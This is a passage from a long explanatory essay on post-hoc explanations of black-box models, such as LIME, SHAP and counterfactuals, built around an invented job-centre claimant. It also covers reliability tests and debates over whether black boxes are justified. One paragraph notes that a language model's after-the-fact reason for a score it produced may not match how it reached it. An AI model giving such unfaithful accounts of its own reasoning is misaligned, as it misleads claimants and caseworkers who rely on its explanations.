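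Restricting the search to feasible changes can also hide errors. If Ana's long unemployment is a clerical mistake, the counterfactual she most needs is the one the program has ruled out as impossible. In the law-school model, the program's solution for every black student in the published examples included changing the student's race to white, which is strong evidence that the model used race against them. A ban on changing race would have hidden that evidence. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore separate explanations for contesting a decision from recommendations for action. An agency could use a counterfactual search for both, but it should run a separate search for each, with different lists of permitted changes.

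### The background population

SHAP's figures for Ana depend on whom she is compared with. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that the usual figures for a whole background population are an average of comparisons with each of its members. Suppose half of the job centre's registrants have neither feature, 10% have only long unemployment, 10% have only a weak job market, and 30% have both. The comparisons are:

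| Ana compared with | Reference score | Long unemployment | Weak job market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither feature | 10% | 30 | 20 |
| Someone with long unemployment only | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Someone with a weak job market only | 20% | 40 | 0 |
| All registrants, on average | 28% | 19 | 13 |

The 19 in the last row is 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 40, and the 13 is 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 30. People with both features add nothing to either sum because their score is the same as Ana's.

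All four rows are correct. If Ana asks why she scored higher than another registrant who has been out of work just as long, the job market accounts for the whole difference. Her own history accounts for all of it if she asks about a neighbour who has hardly ever been unemployed. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison group to suit the question. In practice, an analyst may accept whatever sample of past cases the software uses, and a caseworker who does not know the comparison group cannot interpret the figures.

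US credit law leaves the same choice open. The official commentary on Regulation B, which Barocas and colleagues quote, suggests two ways for lenders to find the principal reasons for a refusal. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the same refusal.

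The reference also matters when someone compares LIME and SHAP figures. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that the coefficient of an ordinary linear LIME fit is a slope, not a contribution. They convert it to a contribution by multiplying it by the person's value minus the average. Since 40% of registrants have long unemployment, the narrow fit's coefficient of 40 becomes 40 × (1 − 0.4) = 24 points relative to the average registrant, which is the figure to compare with SHAP's 19.

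### Correlated features

To leave a feature out, SHAP replaces its value with other values. The marginal approach draws these from the whole background population, regardless of the person's other features. The conditional approach draws them only from people who have the same values as the person for the features that haven't been left out. The two approaches give the same results when features are unrelated, but features in people's records are usually related.

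Suppose Ana's file also contains a marker for long benefit receipt. Everyone with long unemployment has the marker and nobody else does, but the black box ignores it. When Ana is compared with all registrants, the marginal approach still gives 19 points to unemployment, 13 to the job market and none to the marker. The conditional approach gives about 10 to unemployment, 12 to the job market and 10 to the marker. The marker gets credit because knowing that a person has it, and therefore has long unemployment, raises the expected score from 28% to 52.5%. The job market is now at the top of the conditional approach's list, although the model has not changed.

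In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum consider the conditional approach a mistake because an explanation of a program should describe what happens to its output when someone changes an input, and changing the marker does not affect the output.

Critics of the marginal approach object that it gives the model combinations of features that no real person could have. Here it would combine long unemployment with no marker, and with real records it might create a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how the model must then extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data. LIME has the same problem, because it picks a bin for each feature separately.

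Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the marginal and conditional approaches depends on the purpose. They fitted a logistic regression to loan records, ranked each applicant's features by both approaches, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. The conditional approach suits a biologist who wants to learn about the genes and for whom the particular model hardly matters.

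For a caseworker or claimant who asks about a score, the marginal approach is better, because the conditional approach can credit features the model doesn't use, which makes the explanation unfaithful. The choice is less clear for an auditor. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conditional approach can help reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that analysts left out. But it can also make discrimination look milder. Merrick and Taly describe a model for hiring furniture movers that accepts all men and rejects all women. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional approach gives equal credit to his sex and his lifting ability, even though the model never uses lifting ability. An auditor who wants to find stand-ins can directly measure how features correlate with the sensitive one.

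### Explaining a model and explaining the world

All the figures so far describe how a model's output changes when someone changes an input, not what would happen to Ana if the facts of her life changed. *Null importance* (2026) counts a feature as causally relevant only if setting it to different values would change the distribution of the real outcome. A feature can be decisive in a model without being causally relevant in this sense.

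In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so that they knew every true effect. They trained boosted trees to predict who would renew. SHAP correctly showed that the model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who reported more bugs, but reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made it less likely. Bug reports still predicted renewal because heavy users both found more bugs and valued the product more. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was misleading in the same way.

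Advice based on a model can therefore change a person's score without making them better off. Ana could register at her sister's address in a stronger area, and her score would fall from 60% to 30% while her prospects stayed the same. König and colleagues give the example of a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Taking cough drops would get some visitors past the check without making them less infectious.

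If an agency promises to honour such advice, it commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without that promise, people may follow the advice for nothing, because the model can change before they return. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a cycle in which people follow the advice, the features they have manipulated stop predicting the outcome, the agency refits the model, and the old advice no longer works.

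König and colleagues would recommend the least costly action a for which

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 is the good outcome in real life, such as finding work; do(a) means that the person actually takes the action; x is what the agency knows about the person; and γ is the required probability. This is the right target for advice, but LIME, SHAP and ordinary counterfactual searches cannot compute it. Computing it requires knowing how the features causally affect one another and the outcome, which an employment service rarely knows. Without that knowledge, the agency can still tell Ana what would have changed her score, but it should not present this as a way to find work.

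A post-hoc explanation does not justify a decision either. Suppose a tool raises a jobseeker's score because of their ethnic origin, as the Danish institute complained one did. An accurate list of contributions would include origin, and the jobseeker could use that list as evidence of discrimination. In Ana's case, none of the methods can explain why managers set the threshold at 35%, or why people above it should lose access to the centre's courses. The managers have to justify those choices themselves.

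### Explanations written by language models

A large language model can turn any of these results into plain sentences. If a program gives it SHAP's figures, the comparison group and the threshold, it can write that most of the gap between Ana's score and that of someone with neither feature comes from her past unemployment. A caseworker can check that sentence against the figures, but the wording may still introduce errors, such as turning "raised your score" into "caused your problems", and only tests can show how often that happens. If the language model receives only Ana's file and her score of 60%, it has no information about the calculation. It can still produce a fluent paragraph, perhaps about her age, which the black box does not use. When a language model produced the score itself, the reason it gives afterwards is also generated text and may not match how it arrived at the number.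 An agency that uses such texts should keep the computed figures with each one, so that a caseworker or an appeal body can check whether the text describes the calculation or was made up.

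## Testing whether post-hoc explanations can be relied on

A caseworker can check the wording of a letter against SHAP's figures, but those figures may misrepresent how the model made its prediction. A single explanation doesn't reveal this, because a list of features looks just as plausible when the model never used them. An agency can test for the problem by rerunning the method, changing the listed features, and trying the method on a model whose logic it already knows.

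### Repeating the explanation

The easiest test is to explain the same score several times without changing the model or the person's data. LIME usually relies on a random sample of invented people, and SHAP on a random sample of past cases. If the main features change from run to run, the reasons a claimant gets depend on chance.

At the job centre, comparing Ana with all registrants gives 19 points to her long unemployment and 13 to the weak job market. Suppose the software compares her with only ten registrants, of whom four have neither feature, three have only long unemployment and three have both. Long unemployment then gets 0.4 × 30 = 12 points and the job market gets 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 17, so the order reverses. About 10% of samples of this size would reverse the order. Samples of 100 would almost never do so here, but in a model with dozens of features, many contributions are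 closer in size, so their order could still change.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times per person, each time with a new sample of 100 past cases, and compared the runs in pairs. For one type of neural network, trained on a large set of credit records, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs. On two smaller data sets, the usual top feature came first in 96–97% of runs. The list of top features could change between runs even for people with very high or very low scores. Producing one explanation for each of 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per case, so an agency could run five explanations for a claimant in under a minute.

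An explanation method can also be consistently wrong. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a fixed summary of the past cases, the runs became much more consistent. But on the credit records, the top three features under the summary differed substantially from those of a full comparison 78–90% of the time.

Rerunning an explanation method tests only the parts that the analyst allows to vary. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained the scores of 120 people from a random forest that predicts income. Between runs, LIME's figure for age varied about five times as much as SHAP's, but the top three features typically stayed the same with both methods. Patel seems to have used the same 40 past cases for every SHAP run, which leaves out the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured. An agency should draw a new sample of past cases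 for each run.

Patel also rounded everyone's age to the middle of a band before giving it to the model. This changed the predicted class of at most 5.8% of people. But for 46–100% of people, depending on the bands, the SHAP value for age changed by clearly more than it usually varies between runs. The top three features again hardly changed, so it is safer to list the main features than to show their SHAP values.

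Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models repeatedly and compared the lists of the five most important features overall. The average overlap between two lists, calculated as the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one, was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models but only 0.38 for a neural network. Between different models of similar accuracy, it was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five.

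Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are closely correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs. One run may produce a model that relies mostly on months unemployed, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mostly on months on benefits. A ranking that stays the same across both runs is wrong about at least one of the models. Analysts can avoid this by not ranking the two features against each other, for example by averaging over many models and reporting a tie. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings.

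The proof concerns overall rankings across retrained models, so it does not rule out an accurate account of the one model that scored Ana. But a leaflet about "the most important factors" could be out of date after the next retraining.

### Comparing methods

An analyst can also explain one score with both LIME and SHAP and compare the lists. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such lists conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations at work. All but one of the 25 thought that the raw values from different methods were not comparable, so the researchers based their six measures on the features, their order and their signs:

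- feature agreement: the share of the top features that appear on both lists
- rank agreement: the share that also have the same position
- sign agreement: the share that appear on both lists and push the score in the same direction
- signed rank agreement: the share that match in position and direction
- rank correlation: how similarly the methods order a chosen set of features
- pairwise rank agreement: the share of pairs in that set that both methods put in the same order

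Suppose LIME's top three features for a jobseeker are, in order, past unemployment, job market and age, and SHAP's are job market, past unemployment and qualification. Feature agreement is two thirds because the lists share two of their three features, but rank agreement is zero because no feature has the same rank in both.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for court records, credit, news texts and images. The court records had only seven features, yet for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, which had 20 features. In the news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

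The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured faithfulness or something similar. Relying on intuition is risky because an unfaithful explanation can be more convincing than a faithful one.

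When LIME and SHAP disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The analyst should first put both on the same scale and reference, because otherwise the conflict may be meaningless. Agreement is also only weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, since neither method showed the interaction in Ana's score. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more often. That would reduce confusion for caseworkers, but someone would still have to check that the agreed explanation is faithful to the model.

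### Changing the listed features

If a feature contributed to a score, changing it should normally change the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to measure this:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the listed features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the listed features)

The analyst removes a feature by giving it a reference value. A faithful list should have a high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. Suppose Ana's explanation lists only her long unemployment, and the reference is a person with neither feature. Removing her unemployment lowers her score from 60 to 20, so comprehensiveness is 40 points and the feature mattered. Keeping only her unemployment lowers the score from 60 to 30, so sufficiency is 30 points and unemployment alone does not account for the score. An explanation that listed only her age would have a comprehensiveness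 of zero.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose another black box gives 60% to anyone with long unemployment, a weak job market or both, and 10% to everyone else. Ana has both, but the explanation lists only long unemployment. Removing that feature leaves her at 60% because the weak job market is enough for that score, so comprehensiveness is zero and the explanation fails. Keeping only that feature also leaves her at 60%, so sufficiency is zero and the explanation passes.

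*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines conflicts between established measures of faithfulness. An agency should choose the measure that fits what it plans to tell people. Comprehensiveness tests the statement "without this, your score would have been lower", and sufficiency tests "this was enough to produce your score".

Faithfulness correlation tests all the contributions together. It replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the model's score changes most for the groups whose contributions add up to the most. Selbæk and Hammer tested this measure and several others by damaging explanations and recording how often each measure rated the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Infidelity, another established measure, rated the intact version above a shuffled one only 35%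 of the time. Two measures that give higher ratings to explanations concentrated on a few features rated the damaged versions higher about two thirds of the time, so a shorter list of reasons is not necessarily more faithful.

Results also depend on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), explanations failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time on Californian housing data but 20–26% of the time on wine data with 11 correlated chemical features. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on 32 data sets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). More accurate models did not always have better explanations, and the quality of the explanations seemed to depend more on the complexity of the data. A high AUC therefore does not show that a model's explanations are faithful.

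An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a tautology is perfectly faithful. For example, "The model gave you 60% because that is its result for your data" is true of any model, so it gives the person who receives it no information.

### Models whose logic is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real black box, so researchers also test explanation methods on models they understand. An agency can fit an EBM to its own records, run SHAP or LIME on it as if it were a black box, and compare the results with the contributions in the EBM's tables. The method has failed if its explanation omits a main feature or gives it the wrong sign.

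This test can catch simple programming errors. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME software sometimes stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs, and that reading the more obvious copy reverses every explanation. They now check their program on a model whose output always rises with one feature.

Small invented models can expose problems in the method itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives several on which SHAP is misleading. The following two models for the job centre illustrate how this can happen:

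| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 30% | 30% |
| Long unemployment only | 10% | 30% |
| Weak job market only | 30% | 50% |
| Both, like Ana | 50% | 50% |

When Ana is compared with a person who has neither feature, SHAP assigns 0 points to her long unemployment and 20 to the job market in both models. This is correct for model B, which ignores unemployment. In model A, long unemployment lowers the score by 20 points in a strong job market and raises it by 20 in a weak one, and SHAP averages the two effects to zero. Without her long unemployment, model A would give Ana 30% instead of 50%, which would put her below the 35% threshold, and she would stay at the centre. But a caseworker who saw the 0 would conclude that her unemployment made no difference.

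The same kind of test works for explanations written by language models. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) removes a predictive model's most important feature, such as glucose in a diabetes model, and retrains the model without it. A language model may still cite glucose because of its known link to diabetes, but any explanation that says glucose influenced the retrained model's prediction is certainly false.

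### Proof that SHAP can do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) proved that such failures extend beyond a few odd models. The paper covers questions about how a model behaves near one person's data, such as whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise or lower the score, and whether the score reacts to the feature at all.

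The proof applies to methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the contributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties and LIME does not. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the person's own, and some of the background population lies outside the range in question.
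- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any pattern inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks generally are, but linear models are not, so the result does not apply to them.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model that uses only months of past unemployment. Ana has 14 months, so completeness fixes her contribution at

φ = f(14) − (average of f over all registrants)

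Two models that use only length of unemployment can both give Ana a score of 40%, even if risk rises between 12 and 16 months in one and falls in the other. If the scores of people outside that range are set so that both models average 28%, SHAP attributes 12 points to Ana's unemployment in both. A caseworker therefore cannot tell from this figure whether two more months would raise or lower her score. The same problem arises in models with more features because SHAP is linear, so either curve can be part of a larger sum without changing this contribution. By choosing the scores outside the range, one can produce any contribution for any pattern inside it.

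For any rule that turns the contributions into an answer, the theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In Ana's case, specificity is the chance that the rule gives the answer "rises" when the risk rises, and sensitivity is the chance that it gives the answer "falls" when the risk falls. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, for a total of 1, and no rule based only on SHAP's contributions can score a higher total.

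The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads about most models in use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with neural networks on five small tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of them, while LIME was sometimes much better on the tabular data. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which are more common than neural networks in employment services.

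The agency can avoid the problem by testing the model directly. To find out whether two more months of unemployment would raise Ana's score, it can run the black box with 16 months instead of 14. Checking that no small change would affect the score takes far more work. In an example with ten features, the researchers needed about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting that a model was sensitive to small changes.

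### Rebuilding the black box from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer made a case for the defence in September 2026. They reasoned that if explanations describe how a model uses its features, it should be possible to rebuild its predictions from them. For SHAP, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the contributions for many training cases.
2. For each feature, group the cases by value and average the contributions in each group, which gives a curve.
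3. For a new person, read one value from each curve and add them up with a constant.

Apart from the constant, nothing is fitted to make the predictions match. The researchers tested the rebuilt predictors on new cases from 13 real data sets, with four types of black box. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
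| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The predictor rebuilt from SHAP came close to the additive model, a benchmark that uses no explanations, and lost only 0.022 compared with the black box. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, the rebuilt scores matched the black box's scores less well than a constant guess would, so the good results came from the content of the explanations. The researchers conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, and that this counts somewhat against Rudin's view.

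The rebuilt predictors matched the black box's own scores less closely than the AUCs suggest. SHAP's reproduced about 80% of the variation in those scores and LIME's 54%. Even a much closer match would not show that one person's explanation is right. Applying the method to the job centre's original black box gives:

| | Share of registrants | Black box | Rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50% | 10% | 9% |
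| Long unemployment only | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Weak job market only | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Both | 30% | 60% | 57% |

The rebuilt scores rank the four groups in the same order as the black box, so the AUC is identical, and they reproduce 97% of the variation. But the score for people with only long unemployment rises from 30% to 38%, crossing the 35% threshold. The rebuilt predictor therefore gives the wrong decision for one registrant in ten.

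Averaging can also hide errors in individual explanations. If SHAP gave half of the long-term unemployed 10 points too many for that feature and the other half 10 points too few, the curve would not change. The study is therefore good evidence that SHAP can describe how a black box treats people on average, but it does not show that SHAP's explanations are accurate for each person, as a letter to a claimant requires.

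### Accuracy by group

If 95% of the job centre's explanations pass a faithfulness test, the pass rate could still be 97% for the 900 registrants born in the country and only 77% for the 100 born abroad. In 2022, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that explanations matched the black box significantly less well for some groups than for others in data from finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice.

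An agency should run each test of its explanations separately for each group and compare the pass rates. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against comparing the SHAP contributions themselves across groups of patients. They also warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, though they do not measure how often this happens. The agency should also run a separate test for people just above and just below the threshold, because a small change could have altered the decision about them.

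Small groups need extra test cases. If none of 300 explanations fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, but if none of 30 fails, the rate could still be nearly 10%. An outside audit is needed even when the results are good in every group, because a model's owner can make a biased model's explanations look harmless. The auditor therefore needs access to the model itself.

### Minimum checks

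Before launch and after every retraining, an agency should:

1. Write down which question the explanation answers and whom it compares the person with.
2. Run the method on a readable model fitted to the same records, and fix any missing main features or wrong signs.
3. Measure faithfulness on several hundred past cases, separately for each group and for people near the threshold.

Before a caseworker or claimant sees an explanation, the software should:

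1. Run the method five times with new random samples, and keep only the features that are among the top three every time.
2. Change each of these features to its comparison value and rerun the black box. If the score does not move in the stated direction, leave the feature out.
3. Change the remaining features together as well. If the combined effect is very different from the sum of the separate ones, describe the combination instead of listing the features separately.
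4. Rerun the black box for every statement about what would have changed the score or the decision.
5. Save the data, the model version and the results of all the runs for a possible appeal.

These checks are feasible because each rerun takes little time, but the agency has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and defend that choice. If no feature passes, the caseworker should see the score, the results of the direct reruns and a warning that the method found no reliable list of reasons. A letter that must give reasons cannot rely on such a score, so an official has to decide the case on other grounds and give those as the reasons.

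## Deciding whether a black box is justified

Whenever a score fails these checks, the agency loses some of the accuracy that was its reason for using a black box. It should therefore decide whether it needs a black box before it builds explanations for one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would settle that question.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation matching everything a black box computes would itself be the model, so the agency could use it and discard the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and nobody who receives one can tell whether theirs is wrong.

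An explanation can also match a model's scores but misdescribe how it calculates them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Race correlates with both in American data, so an analyst could reproduce the scores fairly well with a rule that uses race. An analyst who gave that rule as the explanation would wrongly tell a defendant that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black".

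Rudin's logical point applies to a complete account of a model, but not to every individual statement about it. For example, the statement "With little past unemployment, you would have scored 20%" is exactly true of the job centre's black box. Rudin's argument is still a good reason to distrust an untested list of reasons.

Rudin also argues that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate. When features are meaningful, she writes, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well, and analysts who understand a model can often improve the data. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The Swiss and German comparisons partly support her, since the gaps were small but not zero.

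Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 items of information, so if staff mistype 1% of the items, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. The score also doesn't include the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who doesn't know this may not allow for it. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so the example is stronger evidence against secrecy and long forms than against complicated models.

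Rudin wants sellers of black boxes to bear the burden of proof, and suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make organisations report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The stricter rule would not settle the job centre's choice, because a black box that finds 6 more people per 1,000 performs slightly better than the interpretable model. The weaker rule would at least show managers how much accuracy they gain from the black box. Rudin accepts that some field may need a black box, but she has not found such a field in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

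### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London defended medical black boxes in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors could justify both drugs by their results. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

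A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. One can also defend the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, because the prediction was correct under the usual care. The remedy for its misuse is to test a model for the exact decision it will inform.

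Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* because they doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, adds that explanations can still help auditors find flaws and biases. Rudin and Ghassemi both consider post-hoc explanations unreliable. Rudin would therefore give up the black box, but Ghassemi would instead stop relying on explanations for individual patients.

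Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model benefits patients only if doctors use it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black box could correct 10 of a hospital's wrong diagnoses and a readable tool only 8. If doctors follow the black box half the time and the readable tool three-quarters of the time, the black box corrects 5 diagnoses and the readable tool 6. But doctors might equally trust a readable tool too much. The reply therefore strengthens the demand for validation, though the trial has to measure patient outcomes when doctors use the tool.

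The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a model can fail when the population or the forms change, whereas aspirin works the same way next year and in the next town. Amsterdam's Smart Check did well on old applications but not in the live pilot. London's argument therefore supports only black boxes that have passed a live trial and remain under observation.

Astronomers face a similar problem when they turn sparse radio signals into pictures of black holes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can trust machine learning without understanding its calculations, provided that other methods independently check the results. A radiologist can check a model's result by looking at the same scan, but a caseworker has no comparable second method for predicting whether Ana will find work.

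### The right to reasons

If institutions owe people reasons for their decisions, accuracy alone cannot justify a black box. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and challenge mistakes. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. For explanation to be a right, it must protect an important interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden.

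She asks agencies to state their general rules, justify them, and provide free experts who can help people use that information. They would not have to reconstruct every calculation. Her example is a set of debt notices that the Australian government sent to people on benefits. The government used a simple average, not a predictive model, and assumed that income was spread evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no income and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest such mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

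Vredenburgh would rule out black boxes that deny people a chance to understand how to meet the rules when the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns something they are entitled to. She allows more abstract explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs. She also lets an institution keep a complex model and explain it by a simpler rule, and relies on post-hoc techniques to produce that rule with little effort. This is the weakest step in her argument, because such techniques often fail reliability tests and she herself considers false explanations useless or harmful. For entitlements, an agency should use a readable model or limit its explanations to statements it has confirmed by rerunning the black box.

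According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary of Seth Lazar's paper by the research group MINT, Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems could make this impossible. *"Just" accuracy?* takes London's argument seriously but holds that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources. Although a patient taking lithium mainly wants it to work, someone passed over for an organ can reasonably ask why another patient received it.

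According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation because it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An outside audit may protect people better, since it can correct errors for those who would never appeal. But an audit can't fully replace giving people reasons, because statistics about thousands of decisions won't show someone that their own file wrongly lists a qualification.

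### Six questions to ask in order

The answer depends on the decision, so an agency should work through these questions for each use of a model:

1. Is the gain real at the threshold? If the gain in correct decisions could easily be chance, the agency should use the readable model.
2. Who gains and who loses? The job centre's net gain of 6 people leaves out the 20 whom only the tree found. If most of them were born abroad, that would be a serious cost.
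3. Can staff catch errors without reading the model? They can if they have separate evidence about the case, such as a scan, but not if the score is all they have.
4. Do outcomes arrive soon enough to check it? By the time the first month's registrants reach a year, the job centre has scored 12,000 people. The agency also needs outcomes for people the model turned down.
5. Must the agency give reasons? If the law requires them, or the decision can take away something people are entitled to, a black box is acceptable only if the agency can give reasons it has confirmed.
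6. Could better data or a readable non-linear model achieve the same gain? Asking registrants whether they have a job offer might improve predictions more than changing the model would.

The question about collecting new data comes last because it takes the most work to answer, and by then the agency knows how large a gain it has to match. A black box is justified if its gain holds up under the first two questions, the agency can detect errors through separate evidence or outcomes that arrive soon after the decision, the agency can meet any duty to give reasons, and no readable alternative performs nearly as well.

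### A break-even calculation

Suppose that 20 job centres like the invented one register 20,000 people in a month. If the black box makes 6 more correct placements per 1,000 registrants, it correctly places 120 more people who need support. Suppose also that 3% of records contain an error and that a fifth of these errors change the decision. Then 600 records are faulty, and their errors cause 120 wrong decisions.

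If readable reasons would let people expose all 120, the black box loses its entire advantage, and the extra work of testing its explanations puts it behind. If they would expose only a few, the black box wins. The table assumes that nobody would discover these errors under the black box, and counts a corrected decision as equal to an extra correct placement:

| Wrong decisions that readable reasons expose | Errors in 3% of records | Errors in 6% of records |
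|---|---|---|
| All | Level | Black box behind by 120 |
| Half | Black box ahead by 60 | Level |
| One in ten | Black box ahead by 108 | Black box ahead by 96 |

In general, the black box's advantage is

N × (g − e × f × c × w)

N is the number of people, and g is the gain in correct placements per person. The share of records with an error is e, and f is the share of those errors that change the decision. The share of wrong decisions that only readable reasons would expose is c, and w is the value of correcting one such decision relative to one extra correct placement.

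It would be hard for c to reach 100%, because many people do not check official letters, and those who benefit from an error have little reason to report it. An agency can also reduce c by helping people find errors when it uses the black box. For example, before it decides Ben's case, it could rerun the model to find which few entries in his record would change his result, and ask him to confirm them.

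The value of w is partly a moral judgement. Correcting Ben's record would raise his score from 25% to 50%. If he then took a place from someone with a 25% risk, the programme would reach, on average, only 0.25 more of the people it is meant for. By that count w is 0.25, and correcting all 120 decisions is worth 30 extra placements. However, an agency that turns someone away because of its own clerical error has wronged them, even if they soon find work. Managers who take that view might set w at 1 or higher.

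The calculation leaves out errors that affect many people at once. Suppose the centres record maternity leave as unemployment for 400 registrants, and this leads to wrong decisions for 200 of them. If letters give "more than 12 months of past unemployment" as a reason, a few complaints could lead staff to the shared cause, and they could then correct all 200 decisions. One such discovery would outweigh the black box's gain for the month.

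### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

An agency can also combine the two kinds of model, using readable rules for the clear cases and a black box for the rest. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on kidney transplants in the United States, where nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Donation organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, but the kidney deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

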